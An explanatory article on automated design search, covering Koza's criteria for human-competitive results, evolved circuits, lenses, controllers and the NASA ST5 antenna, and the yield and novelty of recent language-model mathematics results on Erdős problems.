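# Automated search as a source of new human-competitive designs: the record, its pace and the forecasts

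## What counts as a human-competitive design found by automated search?

In automated search, a computer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, tests them, and uses the scores to choose what to keep or try next. Since the 1990s, engineers and mathematicians have used it to produce circuits, antennas, lenses, algorithms and proofs, some of which match or beat the work of skilled people. Alan Turing had already written of a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, and in 1975 John Holland worked out a version in which a population of candidates competes and recombines. Genetic programming applies Holland's method to candidates that are computer programs. John Koza of Stanford University, whose 1992 book made the case for genetic programming, calls its output "human-competitive" when it compares well with human work. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza,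 2010) defines the term by eight criteria, of which a result needs to meet only one.

### The search loop

Every system of this type has four parts: a way to write down a candidate (as a formula, a parts list or a proof), a way to vary candidates by altering one or combining two, an evaluator that scores each candidate automatically, and a selection rule that determines which candidates the next round builds on. In evolutionary computation, the evaluator is called the fitness function.

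One search small enough to work by hand looks for a formula that turns the inputs 1, 2 and 3 into the outputs 3, 7 and 13. Candidates are formulas built from the input x, whole numbers, addition and multiplication. The evaluator adds up how far a formula's output is from the target at each input, so zero is a perfect score. After each round, the program keeps the two best formulas and makes two new ones from them.

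| Round | Candidate | Outputs for 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | x + 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 14 |
| Start | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 12 |
| Start | x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 11 |
| Start | x · x | 1, 4, 9 | 9 |
| Generation 1 | 3 · x | 3, 6, 9 | 5 |
| Generation 1 | x · x + x | 2, 6, 12 | 3 |
| Generation 2 | x · x + 3 · x | 4, 10, 18 | 9 |
| Generation 2 | x · x + x + 1 | 3, 7, 13 | 0 |

The search starts with four random formulas, of which x · x and x + x survive. In generation 1, a mutation changes one x in x · x to 3, giving 3 · x, and a recombination replaces one x in x + x with x · x, giving x · x + x. Both children have lower errors than both parents, so the parents are dropped. In generation 2, a recombination replaces the lone x in x · x + x with 3 · x, which raises the error from 3 to 9. A mutation that adds 1 to x · x + x brings the error to zero, and the search stops after eight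 evaluations.

Real searches discard far more candidates than this rigged example, and their parts are more elaborate. In Koza's work on circuits, a candidate is a set of instructions for building a circuit, often from a single wire. A simulator evaluates each candidate, and simulation took most of the computer time for most of the results on Koza's list. The best candidate in the first random round usually has only one or a few working parts, because a random structure with many parts almost never has them all connected and sized correctly. A simple structure can be partly right, as x · x was, which gives the search enough to build on.

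Systems based on large language models use the same loop, but the model writes the variations. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's Aletheia. A generator drafts a solution to a mathematical problem, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser repairs them, until the verifier approves the solution or the attempts run out. All three components use a language model and work in ordinary prose, so the verifier can be wrong.

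In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports that 212 answers passed the verifier. Human mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős plainly did not intend, often a trivial one.

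A stricter evaluator removes the flawed proofs. If a candidate proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step. But the program only checks that the proof establishes the statement it was given. People still have to check whether that statement captures the intended question and whether someone has already published the answer. Most of the trouble over the word "new" comes from these two questions.

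### The eight criteria

In plain words, a machine-made result is human-competitive under Koza's definition if at least one of these holds:

- **A.** It once earned a patent, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
- **B.** It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science.
- **C.** It equals or beats an entry in a database or archive that an international panel of experts maintains.
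- **D.** A journal would publish it now as new science, whatever its origin.
- **E.** It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made a series of improvements.
- **F.** It equals or beats something that counted as an achievement in its field when someone first found it.
- **G.** It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- **H.** It holds its own, or wins, in a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

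Only criterion D always requires something new. A program that arrives at a filter from a 1917 patent passes under A, as one of Koza's did. Engineers learn nothing from the result that they could not have read in the patent, but it does show that the search can reach a design that an examiner judged inventive by the standards of 1917. Matching a published result, under B, is a similar achievement, measured by the standards that journal referees applied at the time of publication. Novelty is harder to establish because the design must be compared with everything known when it is produced. Of the 31 patent-related results that Koza counted by 2010, 29 duplicated or infringed an existing patent and only two were patentable new inventions.

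The older criteria are reasonable for testing a young method, because when the answer is already known, the experimenter can tell whether the search has succeeded. But it is misleading to add these matches to the new inventions and call the total a number of discoveries.

The field's own prize has since tightened its criteria. The Humies have rewarded human-competitive results from evolutionary computation every year since 2004, and from the 2026 competition on they replace the original eight criteria with four. An entry must now qualify as a patentable new invention, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as a new scientific result, beat the most recent human solution to a problem of indisputable difficulty, or win a regulated contest. The new criteria drop the phrases "equal to" and "holds its own", which covered results that only matched human work. A count of human-competitive results from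 before and after the change therefore mixes two definitions, and a result that qualified in 2010 might not qualify now.

Under both sets of rules, the standard is supposed to come from outside. The organisers ask for an "arms length" judgement, one that does not depend on the opinion of the authors, their employer or their close associates. The two most common sources of such a judgement are patents and journals, which have different requirements.

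### What a patent requires and what a journal requires

To be patented in the United States, an invention must be new, non-obvious and useful. It must also be a "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter", or an improvement on one, according to the statute as quoted in FindLaw's *What Can Be Patented*.

The usefulness requirement is easy to meet. According to IPWatchdog (2017), a trade publication on patent law, an invention fails only if it is totally incapable of achieving a useful result, and a version that works crudely passes. Novelty means that no single earlier source discloses the invention. Non-obviousness is stricter, because the invention must not have been obvious to an ordinary practitioner of the field, given what was already known. An examiner may combine several earlier documents to judge this, according to the legal explainer *What is patentability* (2005),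 so a design that appears in no single document can still fail.

Nothing in this list requires an invention to be better than what exists, so a new but inferior design can still earn a patent. Koza likewise notes that the old patents genetic programming matched each describe one solution among many, and not necessarily the best one.

Journals don't require a result to have a practical use or to fall within a list of permitted categories. They can therefore publish a theorem about prime numbers that couldn't be patented, while a patentable shelf bracket may interest no journal. Journals do expect an account that others can check. The 2025 call for the Humies summarizes the usual standard: a clear problem, the methods, the results, and enough information for someone else to replicate the work. Referees also judge whether the result is interesting enough to print, which depends on taste and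 the field's current concerns.

Correctness alone gets a result only part of the way. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, breaks mathematical problem-solving into stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI tools have sped up the generation and verification of proofs, and Tao expects correct proofs to pile up in front of the slower human stages. (Whether an inventor or author can be a machine at all is a separate legal question.)

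### Rediscovery and novelty

A rediscovery is a result that a system reached by itself but that people already had. An outside observer cannot always distinguish it from an answer the system looked up. Of the 13 Aletheia answers that were correct and addressed the intended question, five were solutions that Aletheia had found in the literature. Three were rediscoveries, in which Aletheia produced its own solution and human auditors then located an earlier one. The other five seemed new.

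The number of problems classed as new was once nine. It fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues later moved one more problem from "new" to "rediscovered", leaving four. They call their classification at best an upper bound on novelty, which seems right, because a literature search can only lower the count. They also found searching the literature harder than checking the mathematics.

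Part of the difficulty is the word "open". Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that on Bloom's site it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one, so a problem can be listed as open even if nobody has worked on it. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, but most of that help had been literature search.

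Newer systems have begun to automate the check. In October 2026 *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent, was told to find an open problem and improve on the best known result. The run took an hour and 42 minutes and cost $9.86. The agent would have reported that it had beaten a record of 215, but an audit step found a public code that had already done so.

How much a rediscovery proves depends on whether the system had access to the earlier solution. Koza's genetic programming starts from random candidates and isn't given the human solution, so when it arrives at an old patent, the result comes from the search and from the people who chose the representation and the evaluator. A language model's training data may have included the solution or a paraphrase of it. Feng and colleagues found no copying in Aletheia's reasoning logs for the rediscovered cases, but they accept that the model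 could have absorbed an answer indirectly, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

### Yield, pace and importance

Laboratories, funders and governments use the record of machine discoveries to decide how much computing power to buy, how many people to employ to check the results, and how soon to prepare for AI that speeds up research. Those decisions depend on the number of discoveries each year, their cost and their importance, and one of these can rise while another falls.

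Yield is the number of successes divided by what was spent, counted in attempts, money or computation. The toy search above had a yield of one success in eight evaluations. For serious problems, the amount spent is usually missing. Tao complains that successes are announced and failures are not, and that the number of attempts, the computing power and the human help often go undisclosed. Ten announced solutions might come from 20 attempts or from 2,000, a hundredfold difference in yield that a reader of the announcement cannot see. A database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, built by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, showed a success rate of one to two percent, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in early 2026. Surveys of published claims lack the same information. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tabulates 50 open-problem records but does not treat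 them as a definitive count of problems that AI has solved.

Even when the denominator is disclosed, a success rate depends on which results and attempts are counted. The Aletheia run's rate can accurately be reported as 31.5 percent, because 63 of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade were technically correct, or as 0.6 percent, because the 700 problems attempted yielded four new results.

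*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement so far because it fixed the problems, the number of attempts and the spending limits in advance. It chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four models none. At $300 an attempt, that is roughly $10,000 per result. Further, less systematic attempts with the same model raised the total to five, after more than $220,000 of computing, or at least $44,000 per result. The number of results per dollar therefore fell to about a quarter. The fall would be smaller for a search that moved on after each success, because some of the extra money went on solving the same conjectures again.

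Pace is the number of accepted new results per unit of calendar time, regardless of the resources used. By this measure, progress on the same list looks much faster. All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, and by October 29 people and machines had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's public record. A single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs included solutions to many of the 17. This is consistent with the figure of two of 68, which counts only what one model solved on a fixed budget. The 17 include solutions by anyone in under three months, and nobody has added up the total effort behind them.

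To credit a new system with a pace of results, one also needs the base rate, which is how often such results appeared before the system came into use. If people were solving four problems a year from a list and the total rises to six once a system arrives, the system accounts for at most two of the six, unless people stopped trying. For the 68 conjectures the base rate must have been low, since most were still open after attracting a great deal of attention in recent decades. For the obscure problems on Bloom's site the base rate is close to meaningless, because a question that nobody has tried has a low base rate however easy or hard it is. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* quotes Tao's warning that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude".

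*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues, rightly, for reporting a result's significance separately from the system's autonomy, scale and reliability. Feng and colleagues do something similar, with levels from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. Level 1 is for results that are new but fall short of a research paper, which a simple count of "new results" doesn't distinguish from more important ones. They put all of Aletheia's new solutions to Erdős problems at level 0 or 1. By contrast, the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved include Erdős problem #1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". A tally of Erdős problems solved by AI counts it the same as an exercise for a graduate student.

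## What did evolutionary search invent before language models?

Electrical circuits form the largest group on Koza's 2010 list of human-competitive results. Koza and a few collaborators began to evolve them in the mid-1990s, and later used much the same method, with different building blocks, for lenses and industrial controllers. Most of the circuits are analog, which means they work on continuously varying voltages, as amplifiers and radio filters do. The designer of an analog circuit has to choose its topology (which components to include and how to connect them) and its sizing (the value of each component). By the 1990s engineers had automated the design of some kinds of digital circuit, but specialists still designed most analog circuits by hand, and many people regarded the work as an art.

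### How a program grows into a circuit

Genetic programming works on tree-shaped programs, while a circuit is a network with loops, so the method needs a way to turn trees into circuits. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues borrowed the idea of growth from developmental biology. Each candidate is a program whose instructions turn an embryo, a very simple circuit that does nothing interesting by itself, into a complete circuit. The embryo has a source for the incoming signal, two fixed resistors, an output, and one or more plain wires that the program can change.

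Some instructions turn a wire, or an existing component, into a resistor, a capacitor, an inductor, a diode or a transistor. Others change the connections. One puts a copy of a component in series with the original, another puts the copy in parallel, several run a new wire to ground or to a power supply, and a pair of instructions can link distant parts of the circuit. The program calculates a component's value by adding and subtracting random constants. The system converts the result to a value on a logarithmic scale covering ten orders of magnitude, so a tiny capacitor is as easy to reach as a huge one. On some problems, a program can define a subroutine and call it more than once to repeat a useful piece of circuitry.

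A few instructions are enough to build one section of a simple filter. The program begins with a wire between the input and the output. One instruction adds a branch from that wire to ground. A second turns the stretch of wire before the branch into an inductor, and a third turns the branch into a capacitor. An "end" instruction on each piece then stops further changes. If a later program has more instructions in place of an "end", its circuit keeps growing from that point.

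The system makes new programs by swapping branches between two existing ones or changing a branch at random. A branch that yields a number can only replace another branch that yields a number, so the new programs always have a valid structure.

The evaluator runs each program, grows its circuit, and lists every component with its value and connections. The list goes to SPICE, a circuit simulator with 217,000 lines of code, which calculates how the circuit would behave. What the evaluator does next depends on the problem. In the low-pass filter problem, the circuit had to let through all frequencies below 1,000 Hz and block all those above 2,000 Hz. SPICE calculated the output voltage at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100,000 Hz, and the evaluator added up the errors:

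F = Σ W(dᵢ, fᵢ) · dᵢ, for i = 0 to 100

Here fᵢ is a test frequency, dᵢ is the absolute difference between the circuit's voltage and the ideal voltage at that frequency, and W is a weight. The ideal is 1 volt at the 61 frequencies up to 1,000 Hz and 0 volts at the 35 frequencies from 2,000 Hz upwards. The five frequencies in between don't count. The weight is 1 for a tolerable error (at most 0.03 volts in the lower band and 0.001 volts in the upper one) and 10 for a larger error.

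A perfect filter would score zero. A circuit that let everything through at 1 volt would have no error in the lower band and a 1-volt error, weighted by 10, at each of the 35 upper frequencies, for a total of 350. A circuit that blocked everything would score 610. Neither is useful as a filter, but a circuit that weakened the high frequencies a little and left the low ones alone would score better than both, so the search can make progress from a bad start.

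### From one capacitor to Campbell's filter

The search began with 640,000 random programs. A large majority produced circuits that SPICE couldn't simulate, and these received a penalty score of 100 million. The best circuit of the first generation had one working component, a capacitor that connected the signal line to ground. High frequencies pass through a capacitor more easily than low ones, so it drained away some of the unwanted signal.

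By generation 32 of one run, the best circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, with inductors in series along the signal line and capacitors from the line to ground. Its voltage was within tolerance at every scored frequency, and its score was 0.00781, an average error of less than a tenth of a millivolt. The run had gone through about 21 million programs by then (33 generations of 640,000). The group then checked the circuit with a second, commercial simulator.

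George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph patented the ladder filter in 1917, and Koza classes the evolved seven-rung circuit as an infringement of that patent. A design infringes a patent if it has every feature listed in one of the patent's claims. Campbell's patent expired long ago, so Koza's label has no legal force, but infringement is still a demanding test of how closely the two designs match.

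Other runs on the same problem produced different circuits. One was a "bridged T", and another was the elliptic filter that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s, which had been a considerable advance on the ladder. To get a high-pass filter, which blocks low frequencies and lets high ones through, the group changed only the fitness measure. The search then produced a ladder with the capacitors and inductors swapped. Electrical engineers can derive this swap from the equations, but nobody had given the program those equations.

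Koza and colleagues emphasize this absence of expert knowledge, but it applies only to the part of the system that writes candidates, which was given no circuit laws and none of the mathematics that filter designers learn. The evaluator, SPICE, embodies much of what engineers know about circuits, and without it the search could not have distinguished good filters from bad ones.

The same chapter reports four more circuits. One recognizes two bands of frequencies, one computes square roots with 36 transistors, one amplifies a signal a thousandfold, and one steers a robot to a destination in the shortest possible time. The robot moves at a constant speed and can't turn on the spot, so it sometimes has to veer away from a nearby destination to reach it quickly. The evolved circuit does this, although the fitness measure counted only travel time. Over 72 test destinations, the robot's total time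 was within two percent of the theoretical optimum. For all six problems, the first or second run produced a satisfactory circuit, though only a very small fraction of the candidates tested were satisfactory.

Some of the evolved circuits have a structure that looks planned. A crossover filter in a hi-fi system sends low notes to the large speaker (the woofer) and high notes to the small one (the tweeter). *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter*, on the website of Koza's company, describes an evolved version that splits just after the input into two separate parts, one for the woofer and one for the tweeter. Otto Zobel, also of American Telephone and Telegraph, had patented this way of dividing the problem in 1925. Neither the fitness measure nor the starter circuit the group chose favored this division.

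The search keeps arriving at old designs, which is a drawback if the aim is to invent something. *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine* addresses this by treating novelty as another design requirement, so a circuit with the key features of a known design doesn't qualify.

### The 76 results

Koza's list of 76 results covers work published between 1994 and 2009. About two dozen entries are electrical circuits, nine are quantum algorithms or protocols, and seven are programs that play games or solve puzzles. Others include lenses, an antenna for a NASA mission, methods for analyzing images and proteins, a technique for repairing faulty software, and equations that fit experimental data.

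The 31 results that relate to patents are less varied: 18 circuits, six lens systems, four controllers, two mechanical devices and a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order). One matches Robert Willis's British patent of 1841 for a linkage that draws a straight line. Another 21 match patents from the 20th century, seven match patents issued in 2000 or later, and the other two were new.

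The achievements outside the patent group range widely. In 1996, Koza and two colleagues evolved a rule for a cellular automaton, a row of simple cells that each update based on the states of their neighbors. The cells must collectively determine whether most of them started as ones or as zeros, and the evolved rule did this better than any human-written rule. In 1999, Lee Spector and colleagues evolved a quantum algorithm for a logical query problem that was better than any published one. The list also includes a team of simulated soccer players, which qualifies because it finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written teams at a 1998 competition. The list counts each of these three achievements as one result.

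Koza compiled this list from the work he was aware of, and he is an author of about 40 of the entries. His group produced all but two of the patent-related results. The exceptions are Hod Lipson's straight-line mechanism and a vibration absorber that matches a patent from 1911. So the patent record mainly shows what one well-equipped team could do when it worked on the problem for more than a decade. Because the list includes only successes, it can't be used to estimate how often other teams would have succeeded.

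### Twelve patents and two infringements

Matching a patent from 1917 might seem a modest feat, since every textbook on filters now contains Campbell's ladder. The group therefore turned to recent inventions. Streeter, Keane and Koza (2003), in *Use of Genetic Programming for Automatic Synthesis of Post-2000 Patented Analog Electrical Circuits*, found their problems by browsing patents issued since January 2000. They evolved circuits that did the same job as five of these inventions:

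- a circuit whose output is a cubic function of its input;
- a variable capacitor that mixes analog and digital parts;
- a converter between voltage and current;
- a balun, which joins a balanced line to an unbalanced one, for low voltages;
- a circuit that acts as a high-current load.

Evolutionary search soon produced a sixth circuit, a tunable filter that Robert Irvine and Bernd Kolb had patented in 2001. Of the six, only the filter infringed the patent it targeted.

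A second group of six comes from optics. *Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming* (Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones, 2005) covers six eyepieces patented from 1940 to 2000. The evolutionary search started without an existing lens system, whereas human designers and conventional software usually start from one of the thousands of old designs available and improve it.

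The method resembles the one for circuits. Opticians describe a lens system with a table, called a prescription, in which each row gives the curvature of a surface, the distance to the next surface and the material in between. A program in the search needs only one main instruction, which adds a row to this table. Glass between two surfaces makes a lens, and air leaves a gap. The program can keep adding surfaces, so nobody has to fix the number of lenses in advance.

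The evaluator traces rays of light through each candidate. It adds a penalty for each type of blur and distortion, weighted so that all types have roughly equal influence, and further penalties if the focal length is wrong. Once a candidate's optical performance is satisfactory, the evaluator also adds a penalty of 100 points for each lens and each type of glass, to discourage needless complexity. In the first generation, the best candidate for the 1940 patent was a single lens that focused the central rays approximately where they should go.

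| Patent | What the search produced | Relation to the patent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Konig, 1940 | Four lenses, with every feature of the patent's first claim | Infringes |
| Tackaberry and Muller, 1958 | The same four-lens design, slightly sharper than the patented one | Misses the first claim by one radius of curvature |
| Ludewig, 1953 | Five lenses in the same grouping, with 2.39% distortion against 2.74% | Similar, but different in detail |
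| Scidmore, 1968 | Six lenses, as in the patent, in one group fewer | Equivalent performance without infringing |
| Nagler, 1985 | Ten lenses in two groups, where the patent has six in four | Very different layout |
| Koizumi and Watanabe, 2000 | Five lenses, a 65-degree field of view and 5.78% distortion | Different layout that meets the same goals |

The match with Konig's patent shows how precise a claim of infringement has to be. The patent requires the gaps between the three elements to add up to at most a third of the focal length, and in the evolved system they add up to about a tenth. Another condition compares the curvature of one surface with the refractive power of its lens. Koza and colleagues go through the claim phrase by phrase and find that the evolved system meets all of it. But that system came from the run aimed at the 1958 patent, which cites Konig's and is a special case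 of it. The paper therefore has five evolved designs for six patents, so "one in six" slightly overstates the experiment's size.

Koza describes two kinds of design that didn't infringe, both of which occurred in each group. Some used the principle behind the invention in a structure that the patent's wording didn't cover, as a company's engineers do when they "engineer around" a competitor's patent. Others met the inventor's specifications in a way that didn't resemble the invention at all. He argues that this is to be expected, because the patented solution is only one of many and nothing in the search favors it.

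This is a fair argument, and it makes the twelve cases more interesting than twelve exact copies would have been, because a system that had somehow absorbed the patents would tend to reproduce them. Koza also mentions a less flattering reason for the low number of matches. The fitness measure usually leaves out some of the considerations, conscious or not, that guided the human inventor, so any feature it doesn't score can vary.

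One of the six successes, for example, is an evolved counterpart to the Nagler eyepiece. Albert Nagler wanted a very wide field of view and little astigmatism in a compact system of six lenses. The evolved design has the wide field and low astigmatism, but it needs ten lenses. The extra glass adds weight and cost, so few people who wanted Nagler's eyepiece would accept the evolved one as a substitute. It counts as a success because the comparison rests mainly on optical performance.

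The evolved version of the Ludewig design has a better claim to equal the original. It has the same number of lenses, and it does slightly better on eight of the nine optical measures the paper lists and very slightly worse on the ninth. But the search had been optimizing measures of this type for 257 generations, and an inventor in 1953 may have cared about other things.

### The two new inventions

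Both of the new inventions concern controllers, the devices that keep a machine or an industrial process at a desired setting. A thermostat is a simple example. The standard type in industry is the PID controller, which measures the gap between the desired value and the actual one and responds to its current size (the proportional term), how much of it has built up over time (the integral term), and how fast it is changing (the derivative term). An engineer must choose how strongly the controller responds to each. The process drifts if the response is too weak and swings back and forth if it is too strong.

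Engineers set these three strengths with tuning rules, formulas that calculate them from a few measurements of the process. John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published the best-known rules in 1942. Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund developed a newer set in the 1990s.

Koza's group had already used genetic programming to re-create controllers from patents of 1939 and 1942. The runs combined components that control engineers use, such as amplifiers, integrators and differentiators, and took the desired value and the measured value as inputs. In one run, the best controller of the first generation subtracted the measured value from a delayed copy of the desired value and multiplied the result by a constant. It was not nearly good enough, but it acted on the difference between the two signals, which is the basic idea of feedback control. The run ended with a controller that infringes the 1942 patent.

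Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter then looked for something better than the standard methods. They applied for a patent in July 2002 and received it, as US patent 6,847,851, in January 2005. It covers tuning rules for ordinary PID controllers that outperform both the Ziegler-Nichols and the Åström-Hägglund rules. It also covers three controllers without the PID structure, which outperform a PID controller tuned with either set of rules. Streeter and colleagues describe the controllers as general-purpose because a single design works across a range of processes, whereas each earlier evolved controller suited only one.

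In one respect, these two results are the strongest on Koza's list, because the patent office judged the evolved design itself. For the other 29, an examiner had judged the human invention, and the group (or another team) then argued that the evolved design was equivalent. The patent does not settle whether the evolved design outperforms the older rules. That claim rests on the inventors' own comparison, which used a set of processes they considered representative of industry.

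### The prizewinners

The Humies prize gives a view of the field beyond Koza's group. In *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners*, Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014) recorded which of Koza's eight criteria each of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 met. This is also an insiders' account, since Lee Spector and his co-author Moshe Sipper had won eight of the awards between them, and Spector had served as a judge.

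| Criterion | Winners that met it (of 42) |
| --- | --- |
| A. Patented, or patentable | 10 |
| B. Matches or beats a result once published as new science | 20 |
| C. Matches or beats an entry in an expert archive | 8 |
| D. Publishable today as new science | 29 |
| E. Matches or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | 25 |
| F. Matches or beats a past achievement in the field | 25 |
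| G. Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| H. Holds its own, or wins, in a regulated contest | 9 |

The average winner met between three and four criteria. Fewer than a quarter met criterion A, so patents play a much smaller part here than in Koza's own work. Twenty-nine winners, or 69 percent, met criterion D, which requires a result publishable as new science. This is the most useful number in the table for studying discovery, because D is the only criterion that always requires something new. The remaining 13 won on other grounds, such as matching an older achievement or doing well in a contest.

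Genetic programming accounted for 22 of the winners and genetic algorithms for 15. A genetic algorithm runs the same loop, but its candidates are usually lists of numbers or symbols. Two winners used evolution strategies, which are popular for tuning continuous values, and three used other methods. Kannappan and colleagues conclude that genetic programming and genetic algorithms "certainly seem to be winning strategies", but showing this would require a count of the losing entries. If 88 percent of all entries used one of these two methods, their 88 percent share of the winners would not be evidence that they work better than the rest.

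Of the 42 winners, 20 solved design problems, broadly defined to include designing a strategy for a game. The paper suggests that evolutionary methods may be particularly good at creating things from scratch, but it could also be that people who work on design problems are more likely to enter.

Some winners after 2007 were quite unlike circuits and lenses. The 2008 gold medal went to Spector, the mathematician David Clark and three others for work on finite algebras, which are small sets of elements with a table that defines how to combine them. Mathematicians often want an expression, built only from the operations in the table, that computes a particular function. An exhaustive search finds the shortest expression but takes an astronomical amount of time in all but the simplest cases. A construction based on a known theorem is quick but produces astronomically long expressions. Genetic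 programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude, either in time or in length. Clark later developed new theory from the evolved results and published it in 2013.

Stephanie Forrest, Westley Weimer and two colleagues won a gold medal in 2009 for a method of repairing faulty software. It fixes the faulty part of a program with code from the parts that work, so each repair is made from code that a human programmer wrote. Another entry on program repair won an award in 2012. Cameron Browne also won an award that year, for evolving the rules of new games. Most of the earlier winners in that field had evolved players for existing games.

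The repair method illustrates a change of attitude that Kannappan and colleagues noticed across the decade. In 2003, Koza's group had proposed to judge a system by its ratio of artificial to human intelligence, A/I, and to prefer systems that get a lot out of very little human input. Many of the later winners did the opposite and built in as much expert knowledge as they could. Sipper proposed a different test:

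A − I ≥ Mε

A stands for what the machine delivers, I for the intelligence that people put in, and Mε for a "meaningful epsilon", an improvement that may be small but matters in practice. A chip that holds one or two percent more transistors would pass, and so would a game program only slightly better than its rivals, if that makes it world champion. Neither A nor I has a unit, so the formula is a statement of priorities. It suits an engineer who wants a better chip and doesn't mind who gets the credit, but it is less useful for working out what the search contributed, since a result can pass the test when people did nearly all of the work.

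The number of prizes awarded each year is probably a poor measure of the pace of discovery. The analysis by Kannappan and colleagues includes six winners from 2004, eight from 2005, and three or four from each year from 2006 to 2013. If the number of prizes tracked the number of discoveries, evolutionary search would have slowed to half its initial rate or less, over a decade in which computers became much faster. A simpler explanation is that the judges have a limited number of gold, silver and bronze awards to give, so a year with 50 deserving results would produce the same total as a year with five.

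The list of candidates for the prize is also incomplete, because authors nominate their own work. A company that evolves a better component and keeps it secret will not enter, nor will a physicist who has never heard of the competition. A rise in entries might mean more discoveries, or only that more people knew about the prize.

One award can also cover several results. Koza lists the six lens systems separately, but they won a single prize in 2005. Sipper's group won one prize that year for programs that play backgammon, chess endgames and a tank-battle game, which Koza counts as three results.

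## Which machine-found designs have been built and tested?

One of the two gold medals at the 2004 Humies Awards went to an antenna for a NASA mission. The NASA group built the antenna out of wire, measured it in a test chamber and put a later version into orbit. Koza's group, by contrast, had checked its evolved filter with a second circuit simulator. A physical test can expose errors in the evaluator that a simulated score can't, but it takes time and money.

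### The antenna on Space Technology 5

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a meter wide and weighing 25 kilograms, built to spend three months measuring how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each carried one antenna on top and one underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list what the antenna had to do:

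- fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm tall and 15.24 cm across, and weigh less than 165 grams;
- transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209.125 MHz;
- keep its standing wave ratio, which measures how much signal bounces back where the antenna joins its cable, below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving (1 means no reflection);
- have a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, which means radiating at least as strongly there as an ideal antenna that spreads its power evenly.

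The group ran two evolutionary searches. It had decided beforehand, from experience with wire antennas, to use four identical arms, so each candidate described one arm and the software made three rotated copies. In one search, a candidate was a program in a small language modeled on LOGO, which draws by steering a "turtle" around a screen. The instruction "forward" adds a wire of a given length and radius and moves to its far end. Three other instructions turn the direction about the x, y or z axis, and a program that splits into two branches produces a forked arm. In the other search, a candidate was a list of coordinates, so a four-segment arm took 12 numbers and could not fork.

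For the search with forking arms, the evaluator multiplied three numbers, and a lower score was better:

F = V · G · O

V combines the two standing wave ratios and can't fall below 1.21. G starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 for each decibel of gain below 0.5 dBic, added up over about 800 directions. O also starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 for each direction in which the gain is below roughly zero. An antenna that dropped to −1 dBic in ten of those directions would have G = 2.5 and O = 2, so its score would be five times as bad as if it had met the target in every direction. The mission required 0 dBic, so the target of 0.5 left some room for errors in the simulation.

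The simulator treated the satellite as an infinite metal sheet, because a body 13 to 15 wavelengths across took too long to simulate. The group later checked good designs on a sheet of the right size. To allow for manufacturing errors, the evaluator simulated each antenna several times with small random changes to the angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score.

The group built the best antenna from each search and tested the forked one, ST5-3-10, in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lohn and colleagues call it fully compliant, although its measured standing wave ratio was slightly over the limit. They attribute the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment.

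The human comparison is unusually good because a contractor was working on the same problem at the same time. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University had won the contract to supply the antennas and designed a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound in a spiral). In their 2004 prize entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements and theirs did. This is true, but the entry omits that the mission had also issued a "desired" gain pattern, with more power towards the horizon, and that the contractor designed for it. According to the 2003 paper, the helix did not strictly meet the required pattern, but the mission managers were happy to accept it.

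The performance claim also grew stronger. The abstract in the 2004 entry calls the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that both of the first evolved antennas "outperformed" the contractor's.

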